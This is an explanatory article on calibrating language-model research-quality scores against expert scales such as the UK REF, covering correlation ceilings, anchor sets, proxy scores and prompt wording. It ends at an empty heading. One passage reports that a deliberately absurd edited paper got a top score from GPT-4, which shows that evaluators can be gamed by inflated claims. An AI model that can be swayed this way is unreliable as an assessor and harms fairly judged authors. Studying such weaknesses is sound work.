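# Converting language-model evaluation scores to expert scales, and finding hidden bias in automated assessment

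## What it means to convert a model's score to an expert scale

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People now use these models to assess work as well as to write it. Given marking instructions and a journal article, student essay, grant proposal or description of a patient, a model returns a written assessment and a number. A model used this way is an *evaluator*, and the number it gives, or the average of several such numbers, is its *raw score*.

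A model's raw score usually comes from the same labeled scale that human assessors use, but it may not mean the same thing. The model can be lenient, giving 3 to work that experts would mark 2, or it can be strict. It can also bunch its scores so tightly that weak and strong work come out nearly alike. *Calibration* means fitting a rule that converts raw scores to the *expert scale*, which is the scale human assessors use together with how they apply it in practice. The definition includes practice because the labels can be copied into a model's instructions, but they don't determine how often experts award the top mark or which faults they forgive.

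Research assessment is a good setting for studying this problem. Universities score papers for appointments, promotions, internal reviews and national assessments, but the senior academics who score them often lack the necessary time or specialist knowledge. Thelwall (2026) points out in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* that these academics may then rely on shortcuts such as a journal's reputation.

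### The REF's levels and criteria

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's periodic national assessment of university research. It took place in 2014 and 2021, and the next round ends in 2029. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), the results guide the distribution of around £2 billion of public money a year. Universities submit work in 34 subject areas, and a panel of experts in each area judges it. Research outputs, such as articles and books, count for 55% of the overall result, and case studies of wider impact and statements about the research environment make up the rest.

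Panels score outputs on four starred levels. In the 2021 wording, given in Ulster University's *REF 2021 criteria for assessing the quality of outputs*, 4* work is "world-leading", 3* work is internationally excellent but short of the highest standards, 2* work is recognised internationally, and 1* work is recognised nationally. Anything weaker is unclassified, as is work that does not count as research under the rules.

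Each level refers to the same three criteria. Originality is how far the work makes an important and innovative contribution to its field. Significance is the influence the work has had, or could have, on knowledge, policy or practice. Rigour covers the coherence of the argument and the soundness of the methods. For the 2029 round, all four main panels, which oversee the subject panels, have agreed on shared quality definitions for the first time. REF 2029 (2026) describes this as a more consistent approach that does not change the quality expected at each level.

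The definitions don't specify what share of papers deserves each grade. "Internationally excellent" could apply to a tenth of them or to half. Panels decide by reading and discussing the papers; in 2021, two assessors usually scored each output and agreed on a mark. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the new rules confine AI to internal administration and leave judgements of quality to people. For AI evaluators, the REF is therefore a benchmark, and it is unusually well documented because its criteria are public.

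### How a model arrives at a 3

In a 2026 study, Thelwall used two messages to ask a model for each set of scores. The first gave the official REF 2021 wording for health and life sciences. The second asked for a short report and a score on rigour, originality and significance, in that order, then for an overall report and an overall score between 1* and 4*, with fractions allowed. The article came last, either as a title and abstract or in full. The model generates its scores as text, partly at random, so identical requests can produce different scores. Thelwall sent each request five times and averaged the overall scores.

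In this procedure, the model never sees a paper together with the score experts gave it. It relies on the wording of the scale and whatever it learned in training, and the general level of its scores varies from model to model. Thelwall scored 73,489 articles from 15 journals with two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged 2.46 from titles and abstracts and 2.61 from full texts, while Gemma's averaged 2.69 and 2.94. Expert scores for the same articles would have a single average, so at most one of these four could match it. The study had no expert scores for these articles, so it cannot show which of the four is closest.

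An older test shows bunching more starkly. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) scored 51 of his own articles by the REF criteria, then submitted each one 15 times to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Of the 765 scores, 66.5% were exactly 3*, a mark he had given to 16% of the articles. The model never scored an article below 2*, though he had scored five below it. Its average was about 3.26*, calculated from the published counts (the paper's text gives 3*), and his was 2.75*. As he acknowledges, one academic's opinion of his own work is a weak substitute for a panel's, but the model's scores cluster at 3* regardless of whose scores they are compared with.

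### Ranking and agreement

An evaluator can rank papers correctly and still get every score wrong. In the invented example below, experts and an evaluator scored the same five papers.

| Paper | Experts' score | Raw score | Raw score minus experts' score | Rank by experts | Rank by evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3 | 3 |
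| D | 1.5 | 2.8 | +1.3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5 | 5 |

*Rank correlation* measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks. With *n* items and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Every *d* in the table is 0, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value. If the evaluator had put E ahead of D, two of the differences would be 1 and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the evaluator had completely reversed the order, ρ would be −1.

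*Mean absolute error* measures agreement as the average difference between the evaluator's scores and the experts', ignoring sign. It can be calculated both before and after conversion. For the raw scores here, it is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.3 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.86, or nearly one star on a scale from 1 to 4.

That figure reflects two faults in the evaluator. It is lenient, averaging 3.0 stars against the experts' 2.5, and it compresses a three-star range into less than one star. Subtracting half a star from every raw score removes the leniency but only lowers the mean absolute error to 0.76, because most of the error came from the compression. Stretching the scores would reduce the error far more, and the section "Fitting the conversion from raw scores to expert scores" explains how to choose the stretch. Any sensible rule of this kind is a *monotone conversion*, meaning that it never reverses the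 order of two raw scores. Some monotone conversion would match the experts' scores for all five papers exactly. If the evaluator had scored E above A, however, no monotone conversion could correct the order, though it could give the two papers the same score.

Many studies report Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is no better at detecting disagreement, and is 0.99 for the scores in the table. Thelwall gives an extreme case in which experts award only 3* and 4*, and the evaluator scores every 3* as 1* and every 4* as 2*. The correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score is two stars too low.

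A model's scores can correlate with an expert's and still have a larger average error than giving every article the same score. GPT-4's scores for the 51 articles differed from the author's by 0.802 on average. The published counts imply that giving every article 3* would have produced a mean absolute error of only 0.74. Yet GPT-4's averaged scores had a correlation of 0.509 with the author's, so they carried some information about the articles' order, which a constant score cannot do. Users therefore need studies to report both measures.

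To fit a conversion, researchers need an *anchor set*, a collection of items that both experts and the evaluator have scored. They leave some of these items out of the fitting and test the conversion on those *held-out items*, because matching the experts' scores on the items used for fitting is little evidence that the conversion works. Often, expert scores for individual items are not available. The REF, for instance, publishes the proportion of each submission that reached each level, but not the scores of single papers. Researchers then use a *proxy score*, such as the average score of the author's department.

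### Two other meanings of calibration

Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to mean that stated probabilities match outcomes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. An evaluator could be calibrated in this sense and still give scores that need converting. For example, it could accurately estimate the chance that experts would give the same mark as it did, even though its marks tend to be half a star too high.

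In assessment panels, "calibration" means that members score a common sample before the main marking starts, then compare results and discuss their differences until they share a standard. According to REF 2014's *Expert panels*, every panel was to hold calibration exercises early in the assessment phase, with the additional assessors taking part. REF 2029's *Main and sub panels* makes the four main panels responsible for keeping standards consistent across the subject panels. This kind of calibration changes how people mark, and so helps to create the expert scale. Fitting a conversion changes only how a user reads the evaluator's scores, not how the experts mark.

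### Random error, bias and systemic effects

*Random error* varies without pattern and shrinks when scores are averaged. The repeated GPT-4 runs had plenty of it, with 50 of the 51 articles receiving at least two different scores and five receiving 2*, 3* and 4*. Single runs had an average correlation of 0.281 with the author's scores, and averaging all 15 runs raised this to 0.509. However, the average miss stayed at 0.802 by Thelwall's figures. Averaging brings a score closer to its target only when some of the scores are too high and others too low, and a weak article that gets 3* or 4* every time is always scored too high.

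*Bias* is a systematic difference between the evaluator's scores and expert scores, either overall or for one kind of work, and it remains after averaging. The half-star leniency in the table is an overall bias. As an example of bias against one kind of work, Thelwall cites an earlier comparison in clinical medicine, in which ChatGPT-4o mini gave relatively higher scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, than to clinical studies with patients. That comparison used a proxy score, the departmental average, so part of the gap could be real, since a department's genetics papers may be better than its patient studies.

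If the gap is not real, one conversion for all papers will not remove it. Suppose experts would mark both a genetics paper and a patient study 3*, but their raw scores are 3.1 and 2.8. A monotone conversion can change both scores and might at best make them equal, but it can never put the patient study ahead, even where experts would. To correct the gap, someone has to suspect that topic affects the scores and test for it. An *unknown bias* is tied to a feature that nobody has thought to test, which could be anything from the length of the title to the habits of a particular laboratory.

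A *systemic effect* is a change in how authors, reviewers or institutions behave because the scores are used, rather than an error in any score. After reading GPT-4's reports, Thelwall concluded that the model drew mainly on the claims authors made for their own work. He then took a rejected article that he would have marked 1.5*, changed two words throughout so that it compared human surgeons with squirrel surgeons, and submitted it to the model, which gave it 4*. This was a single trial on an old model, but it shows that if such scores affected careers, authors would have good reason to make bolder claims, whether or not their research had improved. If they did, a conversion fitted to earlier papers would be out of date, however well it had done on its held-out items.

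### What "the correct score" means

To call a score wrong or biased, we need a correct score to compare it with. Thelwall suggests defining the correct score as the mean or most common score that a large group of experts would give. This definition is practical because no instrument measures a paper's quality independently of people's judgement, single experts often disagree, and severe and generous scorers tend to offset each other in a large group.

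Converting a model's score to an expert scale involves choosing what counts as the expert score. If six experts out of ten give a paper 3* and the other four give it 1*, the most common score is 3* but the mean is 2.2*. An organisation might instead prefer the mark that two assessors agree on after discussion, as the REF did in 2021, or the judgement of the one specialist who knows the method, or a later sign of worth such as citations.

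The choice of standard also determines what counts as bias. An earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from REF 2021, which Thelwall summarises, found that education research and qualitative research seemed to receive lower expert scores. If the experts' average is the standard, an evaluator that scored qualitative work as highly as other work would count as biased in its favour, while one that matched the panels' lower scores would count as accurate. Thelwall calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether those lower scores are themselves a human bias. Calibration cannot answer that question because it takes the experts' scores as its target.

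## Choosing the expert scores to calibrate against

Two committees of experts will score the same papers differently, so a conversion fitted to one committee's scores will not fully fit the other's. The size of this disagreement affects how many experts to ask, how many papers to give them and how closely any evaluator could match their scores.

### How far experts disagree

The clearest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in both 2014 and 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees differed on 23% of 882 papers. Committees that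 accepted the same share of those 882 papers at random would have differed on about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence also split each 2014 score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i*, $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency explained only about 9% of the variation, and half of the rest came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. An organiser can estimate a reviewer's leniency and subtract it, but can reduce the effect of individual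 opinions only by asking more people.

Reviewers can agree even less than this. For ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of reviewers' scores. Reviewers gave those scores before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, steps that tend to bring scores closer together. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used final ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that paper quality explained between 38% and 58% of the variation, depending on the year. Huang warns that this method attributes any convergence during discussion to paper quality.

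The NeurIPS 2014 figures may have the same problem. If shared opinion accounts for half the variance in each reviewer's score, the average of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 with the average of three others, because averaging cuts the variance from individual opinions to a third. The actual correlation was 0.55. Discussion within each committee would explain at least part of the gap.

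Experts also disagree about work that journals have already published. The closest parallel to the REF is Italy's national assessment, in which two reviewers independently scored each article in two large samples. In *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018) measured how well the reviewers agreed using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 in the first sample and 0.24 in the second, and it was below 0.4 in every research area.

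### The ceiling on correlation

Random error in the experts' scores lowers the correlation that any evaluator can achieve with them. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of its variation that would reappear if equally qualified assessors scored the same items again. The correlation between two independent sets of scores is an estimate of it. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between evaluator and experts after removing random error from both, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

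$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{expert}} \times R_{\text{evaluator}}}$$

where the two *R*s are the reliabilities. Take an expert reliability of 0.5, roughly that of one NeurIPS reviewer in 2014 after correction for leniency. Even a perfect evaluator, with a true correlation of 1 and no random error of its own, would reach only √0.5, or about 0.71. If the evaluator's own reliability were 0.8, the ceiling would fall to √0.4, or 0.63.

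Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. If one expert has reliability $R_1$, the average of *k* independent experts has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5, averaging the scores of two experts raises the reliability to 0.67 and the ceiling to 0.82, and averaging four raises them to 0.80 and 0.89. At ICLR 2026, where a single reviewer's reliability was 0.18, averaging four reviewers' scores would give a reliability of only 0.47 and a ceiling of 0.68.

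An evaluator's correlation with an expert can be as high as the square root of the correlation between two experts. People sometimes use the correlation between experts itself as the limit, but that is too low because it reflects random error in both experts' scores. An evaluator can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.14 between pairs of human reviewers and 0.26 between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the humans. The limit was about 0.37, so correcting for the reviewers' random error would raise GPT-5.1's correlation to about 0.7, or higher if its own scores also contained random error. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation with the humans was only 0.12 on the same papers.

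Expert disagreement explains much less in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), which tested several downloadable models on 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships. Two panels had scored 26 of the proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.62. The table compares the resulting ceiling with those from the conferences.

| Expert score | Correlation with an independent equivalent | Ceiling for a perfect evaluator |
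|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, ICLR 2026 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| One committee's average, NeurIPS 2014 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| One committee's average, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| One panel, Swedish fellowships 1994 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The models' average correlation with the experts was 0.22, and the best reached 0.33. These results are far below the ceiling set by disagreement among reviewers, which Sandström and Thelwall advise readers to consider when interpreting weak correlations. The ceiling would still be about 0.57 if the panels' true agreement were at the bottom of its confidence interval.

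Noisy expert scores also increase the mean absolute error, so an evaluator's error should be compared with a human baseline. *Style over Substance?* (2026) held out one reviewer for each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then compared that reviewer's score and a model's score with the average of the remaining reviewers' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from that average by about 12% of the scale, the held-out reviewers by about 16%, and GPT-5.5 by 19%. This baseline favours cautious evaluators, because a model that gives nearly every paper a middling score will often be closer to the average than a single opinionated reviewer.

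### Whether one scale covers every field

These calculations assume that experts in different fields mean the same thing by the same score. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers scoring about 5 in 2026, the median difference between two topics' acceptance rates was 6 percentage points, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 15 points.

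The extremes were much further apart. Over all six years, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates at that score averaged 53%, and the five with the lowest averaged 7%. Chance exaggerates this gap, since these are the extremes of 55 topics with roughly 80 papers each. But topic still improved predictions of acceptance in a joint test that accounted for score and year.

There are at least two possible explanations. Reviewers in some fields may mark more harshly, and the senior academics who recommend decisions may allow for this. Or those academics may know something relevant that the scores leave out. Xu and colleagues stress that papers with equal scores need not be equally good, and they accept that fields may have legitimate reasons for different standards. But even legitimate differences make calibration harder, because if one field's experts give 2.5* to work that another's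 would give 3*, a single conversion fitted to both will fall between the two and be wrong for each.

As one remedy, Xu and colleagues suggest having reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers. In a REF-like exercise, assessors from neighbouring panels could all score a few dozen interdisciplinary articles. If one panel consistently scored them half a star lower, the organisers would know that at least some of the gap came from the marking, and could decide whether to remove it or fit a separate conversion for each panel.

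### Building the anchor set

The scorers should be people whose judgement the user wants to predict. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, obtained private ratings for 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then agreed on the rating. These are scores for individual articles, which REF studies usually lack, but the reviewers were probably less senior than REF assessors. A conversion fitted to these ratings would predict the school's opinion, which may differ from a REF panel's.

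Experts should score independently, before seeing the evaluator's score or each other's. Sandström and Thelwall cite a trial at ICLR in which 27% of the reviewers who accepted a model's feedback then changed their reviews. That feedback was about their written comments, but seeing the evaluator's score could plausibly influence experts too, which would make the evaluator appear more accurate than it was. Reviewers also often use AI when told not to. Scores from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including those from REF 2021, are free of its influence.

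Ideally, scorers would not know which items belong to the anchor set. In Italy's first experiment, most reviewers could not tell the sampled articles from the others they were assessing, and every article received a review. The second experiment took place after the assessment had ended. Reviewers knew it was an experiment, and some declined to take part. Baccini and colleagues say the government agency ignored the missing reviews in its calculations. If reviewers tend to decline the hardest papers, the anchor set will make both the experts and the evaluator look more consistent than they are.

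The number of experts per item depends on what the scores are for. Suppose the budget covers *B* readings, with *k* experts reading each item, so that there are *B/k* items. Let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance between items in the gap between the evaluator and expert consensus, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of one expert's random error. The variance of the estimated average gap is then

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}{B/k} = \frac{k\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{B}$$

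This is smallest when *k* is 1, so for estimating the evaluator's overall leniency, it's better to get one expert score for each of 400 papers than four for each of 100. But single scores can't show how reliable the experts are, so some items need a second, independent reader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals, used a similar design, in which a second scientist repeated the judgements for 27 of the papers. Items should also go to experts at random within their areas of competence. If one severe expert reads all the oldest papers, that expert's severity will appear in the conversion as an effect of the papers' age.

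The choice of items matters as much as their number. The Italian agency drew random samples of about 10% of articles, in proportion to the size of each research area. Balancing the sample by area alone may not be enough. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o mini's average scores for 117,650 articles varied with field, publication year, the first author's country and abstract length. Whether or not these differences reflect real quality, an anchor set without older articles or articles with short abstracts provides no evidence about how to convert scores for those articles.

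An anchor set also needs weak and outstanding work, which a small random sample may barely include. Sheffield staff, for instance, had put forward the articles in their set as their best. Organisers can get a better spread by drawing similar numbers of items from the low, middle and high ranges of the evaluator's raw scores, then weighting the results to match the full population. Selecting items by the experts' scores would distort the fit, because papers that happened to get an unusually harsh reader would be overrepresented among the low scores.

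The table gives approximate 95% ranges for anchor sets of different sizes. The middle column assumes an observed correlation of 0.5. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 stars for the gaps between evaluator and expert scores.

| Anchor items | Plausible range for the correlation | Margin of error for average leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.28 to 0.67 | ±0.21 stars |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | ±0.11 stars |
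| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | ±0.05 stars |

A few hundred items are therefore enough to estimate overall leniency for most purposes, but a separate conversion for each field would need about that many per field. Detecting bias in a small subgroup can take far more. The relevant sample size is the number of papers, because several judgements about one paper are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* collected judgements on 2,960 review comments but treated its sample size as 82.

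### Departmental averages as a substitute

The largest tests of evaluators on REF articles have used departmental averages as proxy scores, because the REF destroyed the 2021 scores for individual outputs.

Thelwall and Yaghi (2025), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, did this for all 34 REF fields. They took up to 200 articles per field, usually 100 from the highest-scoring department or departments and 100 from the lowest. ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones now outperform, scored each title and abstract 30 times, and they averaged the scores. The rank correlation with the departmental averages was positive in 33 fields, ranging from 0.08 in Philosophy to 0.78 in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience. In Clinical Medicine it was −0.12.

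These correlations have a ceiling of their own, because good departments produce some weak papers and weak departments some good ones. Even the experts' own article scores would not correlate perfectly with the averages. If departmental averages have a standard deviation of $s_b$, and article scores within each department have a standard deviation of $s_w$, the correlation between article scores and averages is

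$$r_{\max} = \frac{s_b}{\sqrt{s_b^2 + s_w^2}}$$

Suppose $s_w$ is 0.7 stars. In a sample split evenly between departments averaging 3.5* and 2.5*, $s_b$ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.58. If the sample covered every department and $s_b$ were only 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.27. Thelwall and Yaghi's low- and high-scoring groups averaged about 2.5* and 3.5*, so the reported correlations are probably well above what the same evaluator would achieve across all departments.

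Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation with the missing article scores, but only if the evaluator's errors are unrelated to department, which may not be the case. In many fields, ChatGPT's correlations came implausibly close to the estimated ceiling, and in three they exceeded it, though chance could explain the excess. In Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, the top-scoring department's articles were mainly neuroscience, while those from low-scoring departments included work such as interviews with psychotherapists. An evaluator that gave higher scores to laboratory science would do very well on this comparison, even if its scores did not distinguish good neuroscience papers from bad ones.

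Departments' specialities can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. Thelwall and Yaghi repeated the Clinical Medicine test with a partly different sample and got almost the same negative correlation. Then Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, scored 107,212 REF articles from all departments, leaving out those with the shortest abstracts, and the correlation for Clinical Medicine became positive and statistically significant. The negative correlations came from the unusual specialities of the few departments sampled earlier. In the larger study, one field's correlation was above its ceiling, which Thelwall takes as proof that the evaluator's errors were related to department in at least that field.

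Departmental averages are especially risky for measuring bias, so ChatGPT-4o mini's apparent preference for genetics over patient studies is hard to interpret. For example, a department that averages 3* might submit equal numbers of both, with experts giving the genetics papers 3.5* and the patient studies 2.5*. An evaluator that matched the experts exactly would seem biased towards genetics, because it scored those papers half a star above the departmental average and the patient studies half a star below, whereas one that gave every paper 3* would seem unbiased, although it underrated all the genetics papers and overrated all the patient studies.

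Departmental averages also vary less than article scores, so a conversion fitted to them would rarely produce a 1* or a 4*. They are safer for checking the overall level of an evaluator's scores in a field, because their mean, weighted by department size, equals the mean of all article scores. The averages are public, so they might have been in a model's training data. According to both REF studies, this is unlikely to explain the results, since the models received no author or university names. The Sheffield ratings were private, and the models' scores still correlated moderately with them.

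### Copying the experts' biases

One objection to calibrating against expert scores is that it treats the experts' prejudices as correct. For example, in a 1997 study summarised by Sandström and Thelwall, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from the Swedish fellowship panels. Anyone who used those scores as an anchor set would be calibrating to that double standard.

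How much of the bias carries over depends on the conversion. A single rule gives a man and a woman with the same raw score the same converted score, so it reproduces the panels' overall severity but not the gap between the sexes. Separate rules for men and women would reproduce the gap in full. REF panels also seem to have given qualitative research lower marks, and a separate rule for qualitative papers would reproduce those marks whether or not the papers deserved them.

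The main reply is that an expert scale is at least accountable, because known people apply stated criteria and others can examine and challenge their scores. Swedish law made the fellowship applications and scores public records, so outsiders can still study how the panels judged them. A model's raw scale comes from training that users usually cannot inspect, and it can change with the next version. Leaving the scores unconverted would not avoid prejudice either, because, as Thelwall and Kurt note, AI systems can reproduce human prejudices and introduce new ones.

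This reply depends on access to the scores. The REF publishes its criteria, but nobody can now check the 2021 panels' marks for individual articles. Another difficulty, raised by Cortes and Lawrence, is that disagreement between reviewers can protect authors. A paper that one reviewer marks down unfairly may get a fairer reading elsewhere, whereas an evaluator with the same bias would mark down every paper of that kind. If an audit finds such a bias in the anchor scores, the organisers can ask a different panel to rescore the affected papers before fitting anything.

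## Obtaining a stable raw score from the model

A conversion relates the model's raw scores to the expert scores in an anchor set. The raw scores depend on the user's *configuration*, which consists of the model, instructions, input text, permitted scores, number of repeats, and method of combining the repeats. Users should settle on a configuration before fitting a conversion, because a conversion fitted to one configuration will often be wrong for another.

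### The 51-article experiments

Later studies borrowed much of their method from two 2024 experiments that used models now long out of date. The first was the GPT-4 test described earlier, in which Thelwall uploaded 51 of his own information science articles with the instruction "score this". At first he submitted them all in one conversation, hoping the model would compare them, but it gave long sequences of identical scores, so he opened a new conversation for each article.

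Averaging 15 runs, as noted earlier, raised the correlation with his own scores from 0.281 to 0.509. (His next paper gives the single-run figure as 0.20, but in the original that is the correlation for averaged scores on his 34 better articles.) This gain is almost exactly what the formula for averaging several experts predicts. Pairs of GPT-4 runs correlated at 0.245, which is an estimate of one run's reliability. The mean of 15 runs then has a reliability of 0.83, and its expected correlation with the author's scores is

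$$0.281 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.83}{0.245}} \approx 0.52$$

The same calculation gives 0.45 for five runs, 0.54 for 30 and 0.57 for an unlimited number, so most of the benefit comes early.

In the second experiment of *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2024) sent the same articles to three models 30 times per configuration and averaged the scores. The full texts omitted references and table contents. His own scores averaged 2.75.

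| Model | Input | Rank correlation with author's scores | Average raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Title | 0.434 | 2.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Title and abstract | 0.674 | 2.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full text | 0.625 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | Title and abstract | 0.571 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | Full text | 0.506 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4o | Title and abstract | 0.678 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o | Full text | 0.675 | 3.16 |

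He also compared seven sets of instructions, using GPT-4o and abstracts. The full REF guidance did best and a one-paragraph summary came second. A brief instruction that didn't ask for reasons did by far the worst, which suggests that the model scores better when it also writes an analysis. Changing the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words didn't improve the results.

These results come from one field and one author, who assigned the expert scores himself. With only 51 articles, the plausible range for GPT-4o's correlation of 0.678 is roughly 0.49 to 0.80, which is too wide to conclude that abstracts are better than full texts. The set included papers that journals had rejected or that he had thought too weak to submit, and ranking such a mixture is easier than ranking a department's best work. In the first experiment, the correlation was no longer statistically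 significant once he left out the articles he had scored below 2.5*.

### Models, input and wording since 2025

*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) reports a larger test, which used the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life science articles from REF 2021. It compares the models' scores with departmental averages and with scores that Thelwall, who isn't a specialist in those fields, gave each article. Downloadable models with around 30 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was weak in some fields, and the 1-billion version was too small to be useful.

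Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, took 5 to 10 times as long and had no clear advantage. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that an abstract may contain too little to reason about. Today's reasoning models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with a full paper.

They also tried adding four example articles to the prompt, one at each star level. This raised the correlation in nine out of ten comparisons with departmental averages, but in only six out of ten with Thelwall's scores. The examples didn't consistently lower the models' average scores, even though one was always a 1* article, so users can't count on a few examples to correct leniency.

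The apparent advantage of abstracts has not held up. For the 58 Sheffield articles, Langfeldt and colleagues found that neither abstracts nor full texts were consistently better. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) describes the scores as "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations", because adding the full text makes so little difference. That seems right for rigour, since a model that ranks papers equally well without access to their methods can't be relying much on checking them. Langfeldt and colleagues mention another explanation, that a published abstract summarises work that has already passed peer review. If that is the reason, abstracts may be a poorer guide to the quality of unreviewed work.

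Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of input. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 ways of asking for a score on the same 2,780 articles. With Gemma 3 27B, requests for a score "based on the title and abstract" produced results that correlated with Thelwall's scores at about 0.2, while similar requests without that phrase reached about 0.35. With GPT-4.1 mini, the requests containing the phrase worked best. Across all 58 wordings, how well a wording worked for Gemma correlated at −0.68 with how well it worked for GPT-4.1 mini. A user who switches models should therefore test the wording again.

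### Which scores to allow

A model limited to whole stars can leave most of the scale unused. In one run with such a prompt, Gemma gave 3* to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles. When the prompt allowed "a value between", each run produced at least 14 different scores, and the average correlation rose from 0.348 to 0.377. But fractional scores made GPT-4.1 mini's results worse, so they also need to be tested on each model.

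Some models do not keep to the permitted scale. *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) gives examples from smaller models that were asked for a score on a four-point scale, including a score of 95 and marks out of five. Software that takes the first number in a response would record these as valid scores. Users need to decide in advance which responses to reject, and whether to ask again or treat the score as missing.

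Changing the range of the scale can also affect how well models agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six standard tests of tasks such as judging toxicity, rating summaries and marking answers to open-ended questions. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one set of scores is consistently higher.

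Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average gap between them was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the scale. These differences are small, and agreement was highest on 0–10 for the open-ended answers and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. None of the items were research papers, so these results are only a weak reason to prefer a 0–5 scale for scoring papers.

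The students changed scales along with the models, but a REF panel's scale is fixed and only the evaluator's can change, so comparing each model with itself is more relevant. Li and colleagues mapped every score to a range of 0 to 1 and checked whether a model's scores for the same items agreed across the three scales. Average agreement was 0.96 for moral judgements but only 0.74 for open-ended answers, which are closer to marking a paper. Dividing a score out of 100 by 20 therefore doesn't reliably give the score the model would have given out of five.

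### Combining repeated scores

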